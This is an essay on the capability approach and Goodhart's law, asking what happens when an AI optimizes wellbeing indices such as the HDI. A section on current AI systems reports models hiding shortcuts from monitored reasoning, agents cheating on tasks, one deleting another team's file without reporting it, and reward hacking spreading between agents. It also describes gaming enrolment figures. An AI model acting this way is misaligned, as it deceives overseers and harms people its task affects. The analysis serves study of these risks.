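# Goodhart pressure on capability indicators when AI optimizes measured wellbeing

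## Real freedom and the numbers that stand for it

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going by what they are really free to do and be. Rival approaches use wealth, income or satisfaction instead. The economist Amartya Sen introduced the idea of capability in a 1979 lecture, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built it into a theory of what governments owe their citizens. Some of the best-known statistics on poverty and human development grew out of the capability approach.

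Freedom of this kind is hard to observe, so statisticians measure things that usually go along with it, such as years of schooling, life expectancy, election turnout and hours of free time. Each of these is an indicator, an observable quantity that stands for something nobody can observe directly. An indicator becomes a target once a person or system is told, paid or built to bring it to a certain value. Governments have worked to such targets for decades, and a developer could give one to an AI system as its objective. A government or AI system that chooses its actions to raise an indicator is an optimizer. Many actions raise the indicator without making people any freer, so an indicator tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. This tendency is usually called Goodhart's law.

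### Fasting and starving

A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something a person has reason to value, whether or not the person uses it. A functioning is something the person actually does or is, such as voting or being nourished. Sen's standard illustration compares two people who are not eating. *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005) uses Gandhi, on hunger strike against British rule, and a famine victim. Their nutritional state may be identical, but only Gandhi could have eaten.

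Sen (1987) states the distinction more formally in *Freedom of Choice*. A way of living is a list of functionings, *x*, and a person's capability set, *S*, contains all such lists open to them. Standard consumer theory values the set by the option the person picks from it. If *S* shrinks to a set *T* containing only *x*, its value therefore stays the same, provided that the person would have picked *x* anyway. Sen instead describes the choice together with its alternatives, so that *x*/*S*, choosing *x* when the rest of *S* was available, differs from *x*/*T*. Fasting and starving share the same *x* but differ in the alternatives available, so a statistic computed from *x* alone has the same value for both.

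Measures of functioning can understate or overstate people's freedom. Alkire (2015), in *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*, quotes two examples from the commission report on economic measurement that Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi wrote for President Sarkozy of France. A low calorie count may reflect a fast, and a high level of functioning may be the work of a benevolent dictator. Mistaking a fast for hunger makes a free person look deprived, which is fairly harmless. The dictator's subjects look well off but are not free. The second error is more worrying when an AI optimizes the measures, because "benevolent dictator" is a fair description of a powerful system instructed to keep everyone's nutrition scores high.

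### Why not just count resources?

Income and goods are much easier to count than freedoms. The objection to counting only income and goods is that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains this with a bicycle. How much mobility a person gets from one depends on personal factors (physical condition and having learned to ride), social factors (whether local custom lets women cycle) and environmental factors (whether there are decent roads). Researchers call these conversion factors, and they determine how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning. They apply to legal rights as well. A citizen who has the legal right to vote but has no car and lives 200 kilometres from the polling station does not have the capability to vote.

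Income can be a poor indicator of people's health and schooling. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, reports a 1997 analysis by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi, who used a Chilean household survey to test whether income could identify people who fell short in schooling, health and child nutrition. Income alone was not a significant predictor, and any effect it had was highly non-linear and depended on other features of the person, the household and the region. Income can be just as poor an indicator when comparing countries. In the 1984 figures that Sen used, South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years, and China had $310 and 69 years.

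### Ten capabilities or an open list

If the thing to measure is capability, someone has to say which capabilities. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, names ten:

- life of a normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes moving about freely and being safe from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and plan for it
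- affiliation with other people
- concern for other species
- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material

On this view, a just society brings every citizen up to a threshold in all ten capabilities, and abundance in one does not excuse neglect of another. Nussbaum also insists that governments should aim at capability rather than functioning. The American Amish, for example, accept that citizens should have the right to vote, but they believe that taking part in politics is against their religion, so compulsory voting would violate it.

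Sen has drawn up many lists of capabilities for particular purposes but refuses to endorse one for all purposes. He does not see how anyone could settle the items and their weights without knowing what the list is for, and he thinks a list "chosen by theorists" in advance takes away a decision that belongs to public argument. Nussbaum replies that freedom in general is no guide to anything. She argues that a firm's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy a clean environment, and that an employer's freedom to discriminate by race is unjust by definition. At a discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen answered that freedom, like male strength, is always good in itself even though people can use it badly, but this did not persuade Nussbaum.

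Nussbaum seems to have the stronger argument on that narrow point, since nobody can call a society unjust without some view of which freedoms count. But Sen's worry is more serious when the list will be a machine's objective, because the machine's designers would settle the items and weights once, and the people affected might have no way to reopen the question. Neither theory provides a single number to maximize. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) holds that the central capabilities differ in kind and that putting them on one scale distorts them, while Sen leaves the weights to public debate. A composite index, which combines several weighted indicators into one figure, therefore conflicts with Nussbaum's view, and it fits Sen's only while the weights stay open to argument.

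### From being educated to an entry in a register

Being educated is one example of a capability. For a sixteen-year-old girl, it could mean four things: her freedom to get an education, the education she actually has, the indicator used to represent that education, and the record someone keeps of the indicator. Each of the last three stands in for the one before it and leaves something out.

A girl's freedom to stay in school depends on more than the law. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) imagine a rule that makes school compulsory until eighteen. The rule may do little for anyone's capabilities in neighbourhoods where people disapprove of girls staying in school that long, or in districts where there is no way to get to a school.

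Nobody can survey all of that directly, so researchers look at whether people are in fact educated. Nussbaum does the same with politics, inferring that people in the Indian state of Gujarat have the capability to take part because participation there is high. She says it is hard to do otherwise, although a person may be fully able to vote and still stay at home. This approach misses every option that people had and did not take. Two adults who left school at sixteen look the same, even if one gave up a place at school to join the family business and the other had no place to give up.

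How much this matters varies from one capability to another. Sen concedes that life expectancy measures achievement and not freedom, but says that nearly everyone who has the option of living longer takes it, so the two stay close together. Achievement and freedom differ much more for voting or a university degree. Children are a special case. Nussbaum accepts compulsory schooling because people need it to have capabilities at all as adults, so making a ten-year-old attend does not override a choice that the approach protects. The schooling counts for what the child can do with it later.

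"Being educated" is not a quantity, so an indicator stands in for it, usually years of schooling. Nussbaum's fourth capability covers literacy and basic mathematics and science, as well as the ability to think and imagine for oneself. Years of schooling don't measure whether pupils learn any of this, since a year in a classroom counts the same whether or not the teacher was there. Test scores are a closer measure, but The Gradient's essay *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* argues that standardized tests are so coarse that pupils can score well without thinking critically.

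The record comes last. A ministry knows the girl's years of schooling only through a line in an enrolment register or an answer that someone in her household gave to an interviewer. The register is administrative data, which schools, clinics and agencies keep in the course of their work. If the school receives money for each enrolled pupil, the person filling in the register has an interest in how many pupils it lists. Even an honest clerk may leave a pupil who stopped coming in November on the roll until June.

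A ministry that has to show better figures in the register can open a school nearby, compel attendance, move pupils up a year without teaching them, or enter false names. All four can produce the same figures, but only the new school can increase the girl's freedom.

### Why anyone would tie an AI system to such numbers

Capability indicators still appeal as an objective for AI, mainly because the obvious alternative, reported satisfaction, has a worse problem. Sen describes a disabled man who has come to terms with his condition and takes pleasure in small mercies. No measure of contentment will reveal that he still cannot move about freely. Nussbaum makes the same argument about women whose preferences have adjusted to second-class status. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences.

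In those examples, poverty or custom shapes what people want, usually over many years. An AI system that talks with someone every day might shape those wants much faster. Suppose a developer trains the system to raise its users' reported satisfaction. The system could raise the score by helping a user find better work or by persuading the user to expect less from work, which may well be easier. But whether a sixteen-year-old has a school within reach does not depend on whether she wants to go. The hope is that a list of capabilities gives the system an objective it cannot meet by changing what people want.

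As an alternative, the Gradient essay grounds human benefit in lived experience and proposes wellbeing measures for evaluating and training AI models. It sensibly warns that the measures are not wellbeing itself, citing what happened when countries pursued GDP and platforms pursued engagement. But the measures it draws on include positive emotion and a sense of meaning, and a persuasive system could shift people's reports of both without improving much else in their lives.

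The argument for capabilities also has a gap. Capabilities do not depend on current wants, but the available indicators mostly record functionings, which do. Turnout rises if people become keener to vote, and time at university rises if more people want a degree. A system good at persuasion could raise both without giving anyone a new option. Measuring functionings instead of freedom therefore loses much of what made capabilities attractive as an anchor. The loss is smallest for things that almost everybody already wants, like surviving childhood or having enough to eat. Sen's open list has a further weakness, because an AI system that influences public debate could influence what goes on the list. Nussbaum's list is harder to influence in this way, but it has the drawback that Sen pointed out.

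A developer who wanted a ready-made number would probably start with one of two composite indices. The UN Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income. The Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) counts how many basic deprivations, in schooling or nutrition for example, each household suffers at once.

### Two laws about targets

Goodhart's law began as a remark about money. In the early 1970s, central banks adopted targets for monetary growth because past data had linked it to the things they cared about, but those relationships then broke down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, recalls in an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018) that some weakening was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but that the relationships surprisingly broke down worst for the measures the banks had picked as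 targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, clarifies that a regularity can be real rather than coincidental and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Years of schooling may track learning well while families keep children in school to learn, but stop tracking it once schools are paid by the pupil-year.

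Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. His 1976 paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. His examples included crime statistics and school test scores. Under Campbell's law, the number can stop being informative, as Goodhart described, and the policing or teaching it measures can also get worse.

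As of December 2026, there is no public record of a deployed AI system that maximizes the HDI, the MPI or any other capability index. The closest work uses capabilities as a standard by which people judge AI. Ratti and Graves want auditors of medical AI tools to ask how the tools affect patients' central capabilities, and Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, cites a 2019 United Nations roadmap that assesses AI against existing development goals and human rights. Evidence of what happens when an optimizer pursues such an index therefore has to come from governments that have tried it, from experiments and from theory. Governments are an imperfect stand-in for a capable AI system because they are slower and have fewer ways to affect each person's life, but budgets and careers in government have depended on these numbers.

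## How optimization separates an indicator from what it measures

Goodhart's law covers several different reasons an indicator can stop tracking its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides them into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. These often occur together, and all four matter more when more optimization power goes into raising the indicator, so Manheim and Garrabrant consider them especially important for AI.

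### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect indicator. Manheim and Garrabrant write the indicator as *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is the goal. Options with a very high *M* tend to have both a high *G* and positive noise. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives an example from college admissions. High-school grades correlate with success at college, but students also get higher grades by taking easier classes. A college that admits the applicants with the best grades will therefore admit some who took easy classes, even if no applicant changes their behavior to get in. Suppose grades are the sum of preparation for college and easiness of classes, which vary equally and independently. Applicants whose grades are 20 points above average are then, on average, only 10 points above average in preparation.

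According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), regressional Goodhart seems the easiest variant to beat, because an admissions officer can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far to discount a high score. Discounting corrects the officer's expectations, but the college will still admit some of the wrong people, as it would with any inexact indicator.

Extremal Goodhart arises when an optimizer pushes the indicator outside the range in which anyone has observed it. In a district where most children are underfed, those who eat more calories are better nourished, so a researcher using calories as an indicator of nourishment might fit a straight line to the data. That line implies that 5,000 calories a day are better for a child than 2,500. A system that followed it would make the children ill, even though the line fit every child in the survey quite well. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes of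 such failures. The model may be too simple, as the straight line is here, or the process itself may change beyond some point. A discount for noise does not help in either case, because the existing data contain no sign of the problem.

In causal Goodhart, acting on the indicator breaks the connection that made it informative. Test scores indicate learning because learning raises them. If a teacher changes the scores by hand, they no longer depend on learning and so no longer indicate it. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a more innocent case, in which the teacher trains pupils in general exam technique. Scores on two tests were correlated partly because pupils differed in technique. Once all pupils have good technique, scores on both tests may rise, but a pupil's score on one will predict the other less well. The pupils may be no worse off, but further effort to raise the scores will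 probably do less for their learning.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students then ask questions to raise their grades, and many of these questions get in the way of learning. This is called a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. Adversarial Goodhart can also occur without a reward. A drug company that knows which indicator a health ministry uses to compare treatments can put forward profitable treatments that happen to do well on it.

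A developer who trains an AI system to raise an indicator is like that teacher, and the system is like the students. The system may also search through thousands of plans, reach conditions that no survey has covered and change how people behave, so all four variants can affect the indicator at once. Better statistics mainly help with the regressional variant, since a more accurate count of classroom questions would not have made the questions more useful.

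### What an objective leaves out

An indicator can be perfectly accurate and still mislead an optimizer if it omits other things people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem with a simple model. The model describes the world as a list of attributes, each of which a person would like more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to score higher. It measures without error and has no hostile intentions.

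Suppose an AI system divides a government's ten units of effort among health, schooling, free time and political voice, but is scored only on health and schooling. Each of the four goods is worth the square root of the units it receives, so the first unit adds more value than the fifth.

| Units for health and for schooling (each) | Units for free time and for political voice (each) | Measured score | True value |
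|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

If the government starts out neglecting health and schooling, the target helps at first. Moving from the first row to the even split raises both the score and the true value, so an official who judged the target by its early results would have no warning of the later loss. Going from the even split to the maximum score raises the score by 41%, from 3.16 to 4.47, but lowers the true value by 29%, from 6.32 to 4.47. Most of that loss comes at the end. The move from four units to five adds only 0.47 to the score and lowers the true value by 1.53, which is a good reason to restrain the optimizer before it gets that far.

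Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in their example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but they put only the first two in the objective. Total value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes.

Two theorems generalize the example. In the first, an optimizer that settles on a final state leaves every attribute missing from its objective at the lowest possible value. The proof is that if any free time were left, the system could use a little of it for schooling and score higher, so it would not have finished optimizing. This holds for any weights on the measured attributes and any number of them, whether two or ten, as long as at least one thing that people value is missing.

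The second theorem is about how bad the outcome can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whatever algorithm the robot uses, if three things hold:

- The robot keeps optimizing until its score reaches the highest possible value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.
- For any level of true value, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns of a sufficiently strong kind ensure this.
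- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The ten-unit example fails the third condition because free time cannot fall below zero, so the true value cannot drop below 4.47. Household savings have no such floor, since a family can keep going deeper into debt. But the floor in the example offers limited reassurance, because the square root assigns a value of zero to having no political voice, which good health can then offset. Nussbaum rejects such offsetting. On her theory, the last row of the table describes an unjust society, and the 29% figure badly understates what its citizens have lost.

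The theorem's weakest assumption, at least for capabilities, is that giving up something unmeasured always leaves more for what is measured. Goods often support one another. Hungry children learn little, so a system that had to raise real learning would have a reason to feed them even if its objective did not mention food. The theorem is more worrying for goods that compete with the measured ones. More class time means less free time, and citizens with a political voice may use it to block a plan that would raise the score.

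### When a target still works

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Two mathematical papers show that whether a measure fails as a target depends largely on the error in the indicator. Both write the indicator as the goal plus an error, then study what happens as an optimizer accepts only options that score above a rising threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) mostly assumes that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and sorts the results by what happens to the average value of the goal among the accepted options.

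How far optimization separates an indicator from what it measures depends heavily on the tails of the indicator's error, or how often very large errors occur. Sampling error in a good household survey has light tails because it comes from many small chance effects, so an error ten times the usual size practically never happens. Errors in an enrolment register could have heavy tails if a single false list can double the recorded number of pupils in a district.

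In the benign case, the indicator becomes less informative among the top scorers, but the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. If the goal has four times the variance of the error and the two are unrelated, raising a high threshold by one point raises the average goal by about 0.8 points. In general, if the goal has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, the average goal rises by about (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) points. This figure stays positive when *a* is greater than *b*, even if the indicator tends to overrate the worst options.

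Suppose a ministry has test results for 10,000 reading programmes and funds the hundred with the highest scores. Those scores are very similar, so they are little help in identifying the best programme in the group. Strathern's sentence is true here, since the indicator is no longer a good measure within the group. Yet as a group, the hundred are much better than the average programme, and better than the top thousand. The target has still helped the ministry choose good programmes, so it is a mistake to conclude from Goodhart's law that every target fails.

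In the weak case, the goal stops improving before it reaches its maximum. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simplest example, the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of it and follows an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. Choosing higher scores improves the goal up to a point. Beyond that, higher scores reflect only larger errors, and more optimization neither raises nor lowers the average goal. When the goal and the error are independent and large errors are much more common than large values of the goal, the usual result is a weak Goodhart effect that gets worse as the tail of the error gets heavier.

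The strong case is the most worrying because optimization drives the goal down to its minimum. In one worked example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy tail, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Something similar could happen with school enrolment figures if the schools that taught least also listed the most absent pupils as enrolled. A ministry that rewarded the highest enrolment would then choose the worst schools.

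In the worked example, the average goal shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *m* is the threshold and *b* now stands for the shape of the error's tail. A larger *b* means a lighter tail. Doubling a high threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter when *b* is 3 and to an eighth when *b* is 4, so the lighter tail does more damage. This is only one example, but it shows that the damage depends on which options the errors favour as well as on the weight of the tail.

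An indicator can correlate strongly with its goal in ordinary data and still be unsafe to optimize hard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors: if the correlation between indicator and goal is *ρ*, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, which would be high in most social science, an optimizer should select no less than roughly the top half. With a correlation of 0.99 it can select the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. An AI system that compares a million plans and carries out the best one is selecting the top 0.0001%.

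The benign result assumes an optimizer that chooses among existing options and leaves their errors unchanged. This fits a ministry comparing programmes with an independent survey reasonably well, but it fits poorly when an AI system designs the programmes and talks to the teachers, because such a system can create options with larger errors than any in the original data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings may itself produce heavy tails. They simulate a system whose recommendations change its user's preferences, and find that a strong Goodhart effect can appear even in this very simple setting. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversaries out of their analysis and call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in practice. For now, the benign case is a good argument for using moderate targets with well-understood errors, but a weak one for letting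 a capable system optimize an index without restrictions.

### Current AI systems and their scores

Developers often use what an AI model writes while it reasons as an indicator of whether it takes shortcuts to a high score instead of doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts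 about as often as before. The penalty therefore seems to have taught the model to mention shortcuts less, which improved the indicator while the behaviour got worse.

How often models cheat varies enormously. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, giving the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are six of them:

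| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The other team's work was an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. The scenarios are ordinary computer tasks, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often a model would cheat on a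 poverty index. They do show that capable models don't necessarily cheat often, though even the best model in the table cheated about once in 125 runs.

Cheating can also spread from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A government that used a separate agent for each district could not assume that the agents' errors would be independent or would cancel out in the national total.

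### Value capture

A student who asks pointless questions for a better grade usually knows that the questions are pointless, but people can also lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it stands for. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words spends time in a school, a workplace or an app that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their decisions. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about the steps. A student goes to university out of curiosity and leaves caring mostly about grades.

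Gaming differs from value capture because it depends on seeing the gap between the indicator and the goal. A teacher who drills pupils for a test to keep her job may think the test is worthless, and she would probably go back to teaching properly if her job no longer depended on the scores. A teacher whose values have been captured believes the drilling is good teaching, because high scores are now what she means by good teaching. She would carry on even if her job didn't depend on them. An auditor would find nothing false in her records, and if an interviewer asked how the school was doing, she would sincerely say it was doing well.

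Caring about a metric can do some good. A person who adopts a daily step target may walk more, and a country that becomes proud of its literacy rate may teach more girls to read. Nguyen mainly worries that people stop adjusting their values to their own lives and accept a standard that an institution designed for everyone. For example, ten thousand steps a day is a poor goal for someone with bad knees who loves swimming.

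In the capability approach, value capture is itself a loss of freedom. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes forming one's own idea of a good life, and a person could lose some of that ability while every indicator of health, schooling and income went up. Like adaptive preferences, value capture narrows what people want, but it narrows it to what is measured rather than to what they can get. This is also a problem for Sen, who relies on public argument to choose the capabilities and their weights. Citizens who had come to think of a good life as a high score on the national index would see little reason to change the index.

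## What maximizing the HDI and the MPI would reward

The HDI is the best-known index of this kind, and governments already treat it to some extent as a target. Kanbur, Patel and Stiglitz, in a chapter for the OECD, say it started countries competing over their rank. They also say campaigners use the published figures to press governments for better health care and schooling. A minister who wants a better rank may have only a rough idea of how the UN Development Programme (UNDP) calculates it. An AI system told to maximize the HDI would work from the formula itself, so the details of the formula would determine who gained and what they gained.

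### The HDI formula

The HDI has three dimensions: health, education and standard of living. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set a minimum and a maximum, called goalposts, for each of the four indicators behind them. An indicator's index is the distance a country has covered between its goalposts:

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For income, UNDP first takes the natural logarithm of all three numbers, because an extra dollar does less for people's capabilities the richer they are. The last two columns of this table show a worked example for an imaginary poor country.

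| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Example country | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 | 60 | 0.615 |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 | 9 | 0.500 |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 | 6 | 0.400 |
| National income per head (2021 dollars, adjusted for local prices) | $100 | $75,000 | $2,000 | 0.453 |

Expected years of schooling are the years a child starting school now can expect to receive, and mean years are the average completed by adults aged 25 and over. The education index is the simple average of the two indices, 0.450. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three dimension indices, here the cube root of 0.615 × 0.450 × 0.453, or about 0.500. UNDP classes scores below 0.550 as low human development. Benin, the worked example in the technical notes, scores 0.515.

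Small improvements to the example country are worth very different amounts:

| Improvement | Gain in HDI |
|---|---|
| One more year of life expectancy | 0.004 |
| 10% more income ($200 a head) | 0.005 |
| One more expected year of schooling | 0.010 |
| One more mean year of schooling | 0.012 |

An optimizer raises the HDI more by spending on expected schooling than on life expectancy, unless a year of life expectancy costs less than about two-fifths as much as a year of expected schooling.

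The geometric mean offers some protection. Because UNDP multiplies the dimensions together, a country with an education index of zero would have an HDI of zero however rich it was, and an extra hundredth on the weakest dimension raises the HDI more than an extra hundredth on the strongest. An optimizer therefore has a reason to keep health, education and income roughly in balance. The formula omits free time and political voice, so an optimizer has no such reason to protect them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems apply to omitted goods like these.

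The formula also does not depend on who receives the gains. Alkire (2016), in *Measures of Human Development*, compares two groups of three people. In the first, each person has six years of schooling, while in the second, two have none and the third has eighteen years. Both groups average six years. The same is true of income because UNDP takes the logarithm of the national average, not the average of each person's logarithm. An extra dollar for the richest person therefore raises the HDI exactly as much as an extra dollar for the poorest.

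UNDP publishes an inequality-adjusted HDI to deal with this. It multiplies each dimension's index by the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean across the population. The ratio is 1 when everyone has the same amount and falls as the gaps widen. The adjustment lowers Nepal's HDI from 0.622 to 0.437. In Alkire's unequal trio, it would lower the education index by 62%, so an optimizer would have a strong reason to send the other two to school. But the adjustment handles each dimension separately, so it cannot distinguish a country where the same people are ill, unschooled and poor from one where different people have each of these problems. Making that distinction would require a single survey covering all three dimensions, which many countries don't have.

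### Expected schooling and enrolment

Statisticians calculate expected years of schooling by adding up the enrolment rates at each age. Suppose 90% of children aged 6 to 11 in the example country are enrolled, 50% of those aged 12 to 17, and 12% of those aged 18 to 22. The first group contributes 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 years, the second 3.0 and the third 0.6, for a total of 9 years.

Suppose the government registers a third of out-of-school 12- to 17-year-olds. Enrolment in that age group rises from 50% to about 67%, expected schooling rises to ten years, and the HDI rises by 0.010. The calculation uses only enrolment figures, so the gain is the same whether the schools hire teachers for the new pupils or the pupils sign a form in September and never come back. Registering invented pupils would also raise the HDI.

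A gain of 0.010 is large relative to real progress. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Outside the pandemic years, that is the slowest progress since the index began. A registration drive could thus raise one country's HDI as much as the global HDI rose in two ordinary years before 2020, or ten times as much as it rose in 2025.

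Mean years of schooling are much harder to inflate in this way, and each additional year raises the HDI slightly more. But the measure covers only adults aged 25 and over, so a twelve-year-old who enrols today will not affect it for another thirteen years. An official or an AI system judged on next year's figures would focus on other indicators.

Averaging expected and mean years of schooling makes them perfect substitutes. UNDP did this on purpose, to give credit to the many developing countries that are eager to get every child into school but whose adults have little schooling. In Benin, expected schooling is 10.4 years and mean schooling is 3.2. The average seems fair as a description of a country in transition, but as an objective it lets a government make up for poor results with high enrolment year after year. If the enrolment were genuine, the mean should eventually catch up, so a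 gap that lasts for decades would be a good reason to check what is happening in classrooms.

Household surveys limit the problem somewhat. UNDP takes some of its schooling data from surveys in which interviewers visit families, and a parent may well report that a child does not go to school even if the child is listed on the register. Figures from the education ministry's own returns have no such check.

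### The price of a year of life

Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra income that would keep the index unchanged if that year were lost. In the example country, a policy that added $170 to average income and took a year off life expectancy would raise the HDI.

After UNDP replaced the HDI's arithmetic mean with a geometric mean in 2010, Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, calculated the price the index implicitly puts on an extra year of life. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he found that it ranged from $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, to about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's price was less than 0.3% of its average income, and Liberia's price was $5.51. The highest price was more than 17,000 times the lowest, while the highest average income was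 only 460 times the lowest. The switch had lowered the price in all but eight of 169 countries. A poor country whose health system was collapsing could still see its HDI improve with even slight economic growth.

In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, Ravallion calculated what Zimbabwe would have needed to raise its HDI from 0.14 to 0.24, the level of the next country up, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Through health alone, it would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years. Through schooling alone, it would have needed 41 years of education, in a country where people lived to 47 on average. The only feasible route was to raise average income to $240 a year. A system maximizing Zimbabwe's HDI would therefore have pursued almost nothing but economic growth, even though UNDP had argued in its reports for two decades that growth is not enough.

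*Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) found that the index's new formula values extra schooling at many times its economic returns. In the paper's example country, one more expected year of schooling raises the index by the same amount as a 20% rise in everyone's income.

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, defended the new formula. The old arithmetic mean gave a year of life the same weight however unhealthy a country was. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez argued that a country ought to care more about health after an HIV epidemic than before, which the geometric mean allows for. As for the prices the formula implies for a year of life, he replied that the HDI is "an index of capabilities" and not a measure of welfare, so it has no bearing on what a year of life is worth in itself. He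 said the trade-offs show only how much health and income each contribute to people's capabilities. Extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country, so matching a year of life there takes a huge amount of income.

Ravallion replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that UNDP could not dismiss the trade-offs as irrelevant and also defend the new formula for its treatment of substitution, because substitution is a matter of trade-offs. He agreed that the old formula wrongly made the dimensions perfect substitutes, but said there were other ways to fix that. He also pointed out that the falling value of money explained only part of the change, since the weight on longevity itself had dropped substantially in poor countries.

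Ravallion's argument is stronger, at least where the index is to be maximized, because an optimizer would act on a trade-off that looks absurd, while an analyst who reads the HDI as a description can ignore it. The valuation for Zimbabwe is hard to accept even on Rodríguez's interpretation, because it implies that 51 cents a year did as much for a Zimbabwean's capabilities as another year of life. The epidemic argument does not justify this valuation either. Zimbabwe had the fourth-lowest life expectancy in the world, so it was the kind of country that should have cared more about health, but its income was so close to the minimum goalpost that income outweighed everything else.

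Ravallion's preferred replacement is an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* (Zambrano, 2017) found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. Zambrano also showed how to build an index without the assumptions responsible for either fault. The trade-offs are nearly all that matters for an optimizer working within one country, though the rankings probably matter more to a journalist comparing several.

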